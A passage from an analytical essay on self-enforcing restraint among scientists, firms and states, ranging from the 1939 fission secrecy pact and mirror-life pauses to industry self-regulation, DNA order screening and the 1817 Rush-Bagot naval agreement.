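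On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. A physicist who held back would therefore lose little credit. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold further papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The organizers also brought in the editor of *Physical Review*, who saw nearly all the important American work.

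The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were more interested in nuclear power and feared losing the money for it if somebody else published first. They also expected others to publish even if they held back, because they could hardly believe that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind it, and an American news report had led them to think, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

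On 7 April Joliot-Curie's team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it, a scientist in Britain decided to warn the British government, and official research began in both countries. Anyone could see the breach as soon as the paper appeared, but no retaliation could make the result secret again. The US government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that leading American and British physicists agreed to the plan to withhold results and that Joliot-Curie refused.

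Weart judges that the attempt came very close to succeeding. That seems generous, because German physicists had discovered fission themselves and could have measured the neutrons it releases without French help. A pact that everyone kept might have delayed the German and British programs by some months.

### The review committee of 1940

After the war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly did not. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design. George Pegram, a senior physicist and administrator at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. Fermi reluctantly agreed. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen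 that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's finding might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In June 1940 *Physical Review* published a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, about a new element that forms when neutrons strike uranium. The discovery was the first step toward plutonium, a bomb material, but neither man had connected the work with fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested. The breach was accidental, and promises among the laboratories that understood the danger could not have prevented it.

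Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already persuaded colleagues in a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee on publications. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission before printing. The committee would let harmless papers through and circulate the sensitive ones among a few scientists. Breit expected those to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Scientists ran it without government participation.

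The war had changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. By June 1940 German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army. The plan also required less trust than Szilard's 1939 proposal, which had depended on each laboratory believing that every other laboratory would keep quiet. In 1940 an American who wanted to publish needed an editor, and the few editors who mattered had already agreed to refuse. Joliot-Curie's team, which had refused to go along in 1939, had stopped publishing because of the war.

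The committee kept the results from enemies, but it could not hide that it was withholding them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

### Fourteen days

Scientists may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. An American government advisory board proposed this limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock did so in 1984. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the beginning of the body's layout. After that the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people think that an individual exists only from then on.

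Britain wrote the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, and about a dozen other countries have similar laws. In the United States and China, the limit has been set by guidelines instead of law. American scientists cannot use federal money for embryo research, so the usual threat of losing grants is weaker.

For its first quarter century, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos did not restrict anyone, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for much longer than a week. In 2016, a team at Cambridge and another at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for almost two weeks. Both teams stopped because of the limit. Continuing would have been a crime in Britain, but no federal law required the New York team to stop.

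The researchers had more to gain by continuing than anyone had before 2016, because the third and fourth weeks of development are among the least understood and the first pictures of them would have made a career. But as in 1974, the credit would come only with publication, and the pictures would show the embryo's age. A breach would therefore need the cooperation of a research team, a university ethics committee, a private funder and a journal, and any of them could prevent it. Up to 2025, no team had published work on a human embryo grown past the limit.

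In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, removed the culture of human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It asked each country to hold a public discussion before allowing such work, and then to review proposals one at a time. Laws such as Britain's 14-day limit stayed in force, although in 2024 the British regulator proposed raising that limit to 28 days.

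Critics have a point when they complain that scientists accepted the limit while it did not restrict their work, and began to move it five years after it first did. But nobody broke the rule in secret, and its supporters could argue against the change in public. Scientists who want a longer limit also have serious reasons, because many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the weeks of development that the current limit prevents them from studying. The case is good evidence that scientists will keep a rule for a few years after it begins to restrict their work, but weak evidence that they would keep it for decades.

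### The bird flu pause and the funding bans

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone copy the work.

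In January 2012 the leading H5N1 flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would stop only the experiments likely to make the virus spread more easily among mammals. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* puts their number at 40. According to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*, they wanted to explain the work to the public and give governments and funders time to review their policies. The reviews took longer than 60 days, so the researchers kept the pause going for a year.

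No one has reported a breach of the pause. A group that broke it might have been first to find the next mutation, but the main groups able to do the work had signed, and each would have recognized a rival's result when it was published. The experiments also needed special laboratories, animals and official permits, so many people would have known about them. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their disputed experiments before the pause and published them during it, so they gave up less than it might seem.

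The researchers also expected new rules from a major funder during the pause, as researchers had in 1974. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, were preparing new grant conditions at the time. When the pause ended, Collins and Fauci praised the researchers for the spirit in which they had begun it.

The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, in the letter *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013). They argued that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close. According to BioWorld, they also told scientists not to restart in countries that had not yet decided their conditions. That left the Americans waiting while colleagues elsewhere could begin. A pause among rivals is hard to end in stages because those still waiting fall behind, but the Americans had no choice, since their funder,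 NIH, had not decided.

The next American pause began in October 2014, when the White House stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. In this debate the term means work that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The order covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It held up about twenty projects, roughly half of which NIH later exempted. The government lifted it in December 2017 and began reviewing such proposals one by one.

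In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government wrote a new policy. The order also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries the US government considers a concern. An institution that breaks the terms can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

These orders are external enforcement, but scientists with other funding can avoid them. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the virus that causes Covid-19. When NIH officials asked why nobody had told them, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. The 2025 order told officials to plan controls on research without federal money, but *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that the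 deadline of 1 November 2025 passed. The voluntary pause of 2012 covered Rotterdam as well as Wisconsin. A funding ban is harder for grant holders to ignore than a voluntary pause, but it doesn't apply to scientists without grants.

### Editing embryos for birth

CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it fairly easy to change genes in an embryo. A child born from that embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to produce a child until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social consensus about doing so. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

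The organizers set no end date and named nobody to decide whether scientists had met the conditions, so each could judge for himself. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Such couples already had safe ways to have healthy children. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born in 2019.

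Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. He needed a few colleagues, some money, a fertility clinic and willing parents, but not a journal or a public funder. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none alerted the public. A telephone call had stopped Janet Mertz's experiment in 1971, but she already had doubts of her own.

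In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practicing medicine illegally, and convicted two of his colleagues. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The prosecution may have deterred others, but the summit's request had already failed within three years.

One scientist broke this pause, but he did not set off a race as Joliot-Curie's paper had. That paper removed the Columbia group's reason to wait, whereas other scientists still had reason to wait after the twins were born, because editing was unreliable and the public reaction showed how a second case would be received. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to try, but he did not announce a pregnancy. A survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that by 2020, 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy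 with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

In March 2019 Baylis and the geneticist Eric Lander, with others, proposed in *Nature* that governments voluntarily declare a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years. Paul Berg, who had organized the 1974 pause, was a signatory. Under the plan, each country could go ahead afterwards if it gave notice and explained its reasons. Governments did not adopt it. In May 2025 three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

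In 2025, however, a company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could prevent inherited disease. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, had a similar aim. Preventive promised to publish its results and to stop if it could not show that the method was safe. Neither company's research broke any rules. But investors eventually want a product, so more people now stand to gain if the restraint ends.

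Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such pregnancies, which in effect bans them in the United States. A company could still move to a country with weaker rules, and newspapers reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates. Rich parents could then get around the restraint by using a clinic abroad, even if every major scientific country kept it.

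### Mirror life

The most recent proposal concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might fail to attack it. It could then spread and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders not fund the work.

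Some of the 38 had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves. The US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project on mirror cells in 2019, and public funders in China and the European Union supported related work. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that these projects have since shrunk or ended. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a declaration against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating it had stopped.

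The pause on mirror-bacteria research appears to have held, but nobody inspects laboratories for this work. In October 2025, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman knew of no one pursuing mirror bacteria (*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*), and Ireland found the same in July 2026 (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). That same month, however, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues wrote in a RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Kalra and colleagues may have meant the earlier projects, since a stated goal doesn't show that work is under way. They also warned that there would be few reliable early signs of an attempt.

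The pause on making mirror bacteria is self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense for anyone who believes the warning, because they would lose by breaking it. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without mirror bacteria. WHO, the UN health agency, does not consider the molecules themselves a concern. A scientist who released a mirror bacterium would be as exposed to it as everyone else.

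But it only works on people who accept the payoffs. Kalra and colleagues list three reasons somebody might go ahead: rejecting the scientific concerns, believing the risk is controllable, or hoping for a weapon. They advise the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. The usual deterrent in an arms race is the threat to respond in kind, but a second mirror bacterium would only add to the danger.

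The evidence for the danger is incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that laboratories could test this without building anything dangerous. The results could weaken or strengthen the restraint. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules when the feared harms did not appear, and the signatories of the 2025 declaration explicitly left open the same possibility.

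Scientists have not yet turned the warning into a formal agreement. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but in February 2026 Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared one. Several American funders have refused to support attempts to create mirror life. UKRI, the main public research funder in Britain, has only added mirror biology to a list of topics with a risk of misuse. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended measures such as a global forum to agree on red lines.

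Scientists agree much less about those red lines than about mirror bacteria themselves. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a machine that would build mirror proteins. It would make drugs more cheaply, but would also remove a major obstacle to a mirror cell. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker proposed it as a possible red line, while another thought it too early to choose any measures. Drug developers worry about losing useful research. Some people also ask who is setting the agenda. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from the Geneva foundation GESDA, contrasts the public agencies that funded the early research with the philanthropies behind the recent warnings, many of which have links to people who focus on risks to humanity's long-term survival.

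For now, breaking the pause on mirror life would take a great many people. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) again put the first mirror organism 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. Few funders could pay that much, and fewer could do it unnoticed, so refusals by the largest ones should do much to prevent a breach.

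That protection will weaken as methods improve. The UN board expects further progress to lower the cost and let more people try. Adamala and colleagues think that once anyone has made a mirror bacterium that can survive only in a laboratory, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. A pause that now takes a large, well-funded team to break could then be broken by one small group, as the restraint on embryo editing was. Adamala and colleagues therefore want scientists to stop several steps earlier, before anyone makes a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Anyone who went ahead would still face years of expensive work, which would give others more time to notice.

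## Why do firms follow standards that nobody imposes?

Unlike the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist, companies that adopt a voluntary standard usually have to change existing products or factories while competing with firms that may not adopt it. Even so, companies follow some voluntary standards almost perfectly. These mostly solve coordination problems, so a firm that departs from them mainly hurts itself. Companies follow standards that cost money much less consistently.

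Unlike states, firms answer to courts and regulators. These authorities do not impose the standards, but in several of these cases the law indirectly encourages firms to follow them.

### Internet protocols

A protocol is a set of rules for how computers exchange data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a loose body of engineers that first met in 1986, writes most of the protocols the internet depends on, including HTTP, which browsers use to fetch web pages. It has no formal membership and cannot fine anyone. Any engineer can submit a draft. A working group argues about it, mostly by email, until the chair judges that there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people are still unhappy. Senior engineers then review the text, and the IETF publishes it for free. A protocol reaches the highest status only after at least two independent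 teams have built versions that work together.

In its 2004 mission statement, the IETF said that it does not try to make people use its standards or police their use. It asks only that a company claiming to follow a standard follow it properly. This is usually enough, because a browser with its own private version of HTTP could not load other people's pages. Companies fight over what goes into a standard, since each wants the version closest to what it already builds. Once the text is settled, a company that lost the argument still does better by adopting the standard, like the firm that had preferred the other connector.

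The same incentive can keep everyone on an old standard. In 1995 the IETF published IPv6, a new addressing system, because the old one, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. Computers that use only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with computers that use only IPv6, so a network that moved early gained little until others followed. Thirty years later only about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. The delay broke no agreement, and few engineers disputed that the change was needed.

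Some IETF recommendations cost money to follow and mostly help other people. Since 2000 the IETF has asked networks to block outgoing data that carries a forged sender address, which attackers use to flood their victims with traffic. A network that installs the filter has to maintain it, but the victims are usually customers of other networks. Many networks still do not filter. The same engineers and procedure produced both this recommendation and HTTP, so the difference in compliance very likely comes from the payoffs.

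### How networks exchange traffic

The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks, which have to agree to pass data to one another. *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In a transit agreement, a customer pays a provider for access to the internet. In a peering agreement, two networks exchange traffic bound for each other's customers, usually without payment, so both save on transit fees. Many networks peer at internet exchange points, shared facilities where a network can connect to hundreds of others.

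Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet exchange points, ran the 2011 survey. About 99.5 percent of the 142,210 peering agreements it covered had no written contract. In the next survey (Packet Clearing House 2016), the share rose to 99.93 percent of 1,935,822 agreements. The organization ran the survey again in 2021.

These figures count agreements, not traffic, so a link between two small networks counts as much as one between two large ones. Networks also volunteered the data. Many agreements run through a route server, a machine at an exchange point that lets a network peer with all the other networks connected to it. During the 2021 survey, one operator asked how to answer if he had an agreement with the server's owner but not with each participant. Woodcock (2021), in *PCH Peering Survey 2021*, replied that the question was only about a contract between the two networks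 themselves. The network engineers Hannigan and Snijders (2017), in *Interconnection agreements at scale*, call it a myth that all interconnection rests on a handshake. They think a handshake is fine for setting up connections at an exchange point but does not protect critical business interests. The share of the world's traffic that moves under written contracts is therefore probably much larger than 0.07 percent.

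Still, competitors make a very large number of agreements by handshake. A network could cheat by sending a peer traffic for the whole internet to get free transit, or by letting a shared link fill up to avoid paying for an upgrade. But operators constantly measure the traffic on their links, and an engineer who sees something wrong can end the arrangement by changing a few lines of configuration. The cheater then has to pay someone else to carry that traffic. Ending the agreement is the only remedy that Telser's definition allows, and it works well here because a breach stays hidden for days at most and the injured network can usually reach the same destinations another way.

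It works less well among the largest networks, which buy no transit and so have no other route to each other. In October 2005 Level 3 disconnected Cogent, another large carrier, because it no longer thought their exchange was balanced. People who relied on only one of the two companies, and had no say in the decision, could not reach customers of the other. The disconnection hurt both companies too. Level 3 restored the link within days, and the companies agreed on new terms later that month.

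### Diamond dealers

Cheating a trading partner can be very profitable in the diamond business. Dealers often hand over stones in return for a promise to pay in 30 or 60 days, and a buyer can hide a fortune in his pocket. The need to coordinate doesn't explain why he pays. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) studies how New York's dealers traded this way largely without courts or formal contracts.

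Most of the important diamond dealers in New York belonged to the Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members and a waiting list. Members could close a deal with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing). They had to bring their disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who kept the case and the result secret if the loser paid promptly. If he did not comply within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his photograph in its rooms and informed the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty, which had all promised to enforce one another's judgments. A dealer who cheated in New York could lose business in Antwerp and Tel Aviv.

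The club worked much like the private judge at the medieval fairs, but it had stronger penalties. Its arbitrators could add punitive damages, and they once ordered a dealer who had wrongly accused another of theft to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to charity. They could suspend or expel a member, but they preferred suspension because a suspended dealer wants to come back. Expulsion ends the repeated play, so an expelled dealer has little left to lose and may take the club to court.

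Family ties reduce the same problem. A dealer about to retire has few future deals at stake, but he will hesitate to cheat if his children are going to trade on the family's name. The club made entry easier for members' sons, daughters, sons-in-law and daughters-in-law, and it admitted widows automatically. Most members were Jewish, and many lived in close communities where a rabbinical court could ban a person from communal life. Richman (2006) argues that the trade relies on family firms and one ethnic community because selling small, valuable, easily hidden goods on credit is dangerous. Dealers also usually sold the biggest stones at public auction, which kept the largest temptations to cheat out of the system.

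The club failed when it tried to use expulsion for another purpose. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was a price list he published that other dealers disliked. He challenged the expulsion and returned under a settlement. He later sat on the club's board of arbitrators, while dealers around the world used his list. Bernstein concludes that the club could exclude people only for conduct that the market cared about, such as not paying debts. Dealers who refuse to trade with someone who might cheat them have no such reason to avoid someone who only annoys their competitors.

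The club had some external enforcement. A New York court would confirm an arbitration award if the winner asked, and the loser then owed another 15 percent for legal costs. Winners rarely needed to ask, since a court case would have made the matter public and ruined the loser's reputation. Bernstein relied mainly on the club's rules and on what dealers said, and did not count breaches, so the claim that breaches were rare depends partly on people with an interest in the trade's good name. Bernstein also saw the system changing as the trade spread to Asia and dealers could no longer rely on knowing one another. The federation was considering a shared database of judgments to partly replace gossip.

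### The chemical industry's promise

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American public mostly did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the disaster hurt the reputation of them all. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. At the end of the 1980s the industry's main trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members agreed to ten principles and to six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

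Members had to have a program for reducing waste, but they chose their own targets. Each member graded its own progress each year and reported the result to the association, which never expelled anyone for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also discourages rivals from punishing one another, and AI companies face the same difficulty.

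King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's releases with those they expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

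The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others. They were also dirtier for their size and branch, which makes sense because a dirty firm gets the most protection from a shared good name. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. The yearly improvement in total emissions rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward the firms that stayed out.

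The evidence that membership made firms worse is fairly weak. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to find an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in the early years. King and Lenox are more confident that the program did not make members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period, so the program would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at its members. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that emissions fell mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

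In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported a clearer failure. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the program's effect from differences between firms that join and those that don't, they predicted membership from facts that should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as features of the firm's other plants and whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the program existed. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. The result depends on those facts having no other connection with pollution, which nobody can fully check.

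The same two economists found that the program reduced accidents. Their main estimate, from 2,963 plants, was about three fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. The result probably differed from the one for pollution because accidents harm the firm itself. An explosion destroys its equipment, injures its workers and stops production, so a firm that learns how to prevent one has a strong reason to do so. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. The program offered firms useful advice and a better image, but it gave them no new reason to spend money on reducing that harm.

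King and Lenox also point out that the chemical firms were protecting a shared reputation, whereas fishermen who cheat in a shared fishery lose fish. A trade association can protect a reputation by improving either its members' conduct or the public's impression of it. Improving the impression is often cheaper. If outsiders cannot tell a good member from a bad one, the bad one benefits just as much from the label.

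### Outside auditors

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would check every member (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. By 2002, laws and regulations already covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the old program added less and less to what the law required.

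According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a government report gave King and Lenox's research some of the credit for improving Responsible Care, but later studies found little improvement. The final version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic and two co-authors, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after third-party audits began, with non-members as the control group. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

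The auditors checked that a company had a management system with goals, procedures and reviews, but not how much it polluted. A plant with high emissions could therefore pass if it had the required system. The council could still expel a member, but monitoring was of little use because the promise was too vague for an auditor to tell when a company had broken it.

The council now reports a third consecutive year of record low injury rates among its members (BIC Magazine's *Responsible Care companies deliver third consecutive year of record low employee safety*). This may well be true, but like the early figures, it does not show what the members would have done without the program.

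### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Like the chemical companies after Bhopal, they had learned that one bad operator could ruin them all. No law required them to set up INPO. They paid for it themselves and gave it authority to put pressure on its members, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American reactors, has described as an unusual step for an industry.

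INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant and grades the plant on their findings. The chief executive hears the criticism in person. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. Chemical companies in the 1990s faced nothing comparable from their trade association.

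The grades also matter financially, because the industry's collective insurance company considers them when it sets premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, and can owe more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Each company therefore has a direct financial reason to care how well its rivals are run. Most American power companies of that time also had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by spending more on safety than their neighbors.

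INPO can also threaten to go to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox mention that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore seldom needs to make the threat. In 1991 GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, examined whether the NRC had handed its job to the industry. The NRC could read INPO's reports, but GAO found no evidence that it used them in place of its own inspections. The division of labor continues. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 for the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, includes both a part by INPO on the industry's safety work and the NRC's account of its own enforcement program.

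Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, considers it highly successful. The evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care, though, because every American plant operator belongs, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement INPO caused. Both organizations had inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years without catching the damage that workers discovered in 2002, when they found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

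INPO is therefore only partly an example of a self-enforcing agreement. Its members accept its criticism voluntarily, but it is backed by an insurer that can charge them more and a government agency that can close their plants. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman William Reilly said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal (2010)). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Safety is not proprietary* asked the oil industry to transform its safety culture and called for more effective government oversight. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it within its lobbying organization, the American Petroleum Institute. Oil companies compete directly for drilling sites and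 guard their techniques, and they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, but without a disaster to unite them. Customers send a genetic sequence over the internet and receive the DNA by mail, so someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity.

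Screening is a costly standard. The supplier pays for software and for experts to examine flagged orders, most of which turn out to be harmless. Honest customers wait longer, and a customer who dislikes the questions can go to a supplier that asks none. If screening prevents an attack, everyone benefits, including competitors who don't screen. A supplier does have some selfish reason to screen, since it could hardly survive the news that it had sold the material for an epidemic. But no known attack has used ordered DNA, so that fear is weaker than the fear that motivated the nuclear industry.

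The large DNA suppliers have kept screening orders for more than 15 years without a legal duty, which suggests that reputation and the professional norms of biologists have some influence. But in a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them, including some consortium members, shipped the DNA. Weak tools explain this result at least as much as a lack of will, because the researchers used simple tricks that the software of the time missed. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI programs could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. The software makers helped fix the problem before the team published, but the improved tools still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work.

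The US government has tried to use its research funding as leverage, as it did with recombinant DNA. A 2024 policy would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, so screening would have become a condition for keeping those customers rather than just a cost. In May 2025 the executive order on dangerous biological research required officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, American suppliers were still screening voluntarily. The European Commission had proposed making screening compulsory in a law on biotechnology, and early that year the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do the same. Some suppliers that already screen, such as Twist Bioscience, have supported legal requirements. They have a commercial reason to, because a law would make their competitors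 pay for the same precautions.

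## How have rival states kept arms limits that no one could enforce?

DNA suppliers can ask a legislature to bind their competitors, but no legislature can bind rival governments to limit their weapons. Governments also risk more than losing customers, since a state that keeps a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may lose a war. Even so, a few arms limits have lasted for decades without inspectors, and one from 1817 is still in force.

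### Warships on the Great Lakes

During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on Lake Ontario. By the end of the war the British had launched the *St Lawrence*, which carried more guns than Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar, and the Americans were building two ships to match it. Rapids and waterfalls kept these ships from leaving the lake, so they were useful only against each other.

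In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting US secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, exchanged notes that limited each side to one gunboat on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. Each could be no larger than 100 tons and carry no more than one 18-pound cannon. Both sides would dismantle their other warships there and build no new ones. Either could end the arrangement with six months' notice.

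The Rush-Bagot agreement did not provide for inspections and hardly needed them, because a warship took months to build and merchants from each country visited the other's harbors. If one side had started building, the other could have given notice to end the agreement and built ships too. Both had just learned how expensive such a race was.

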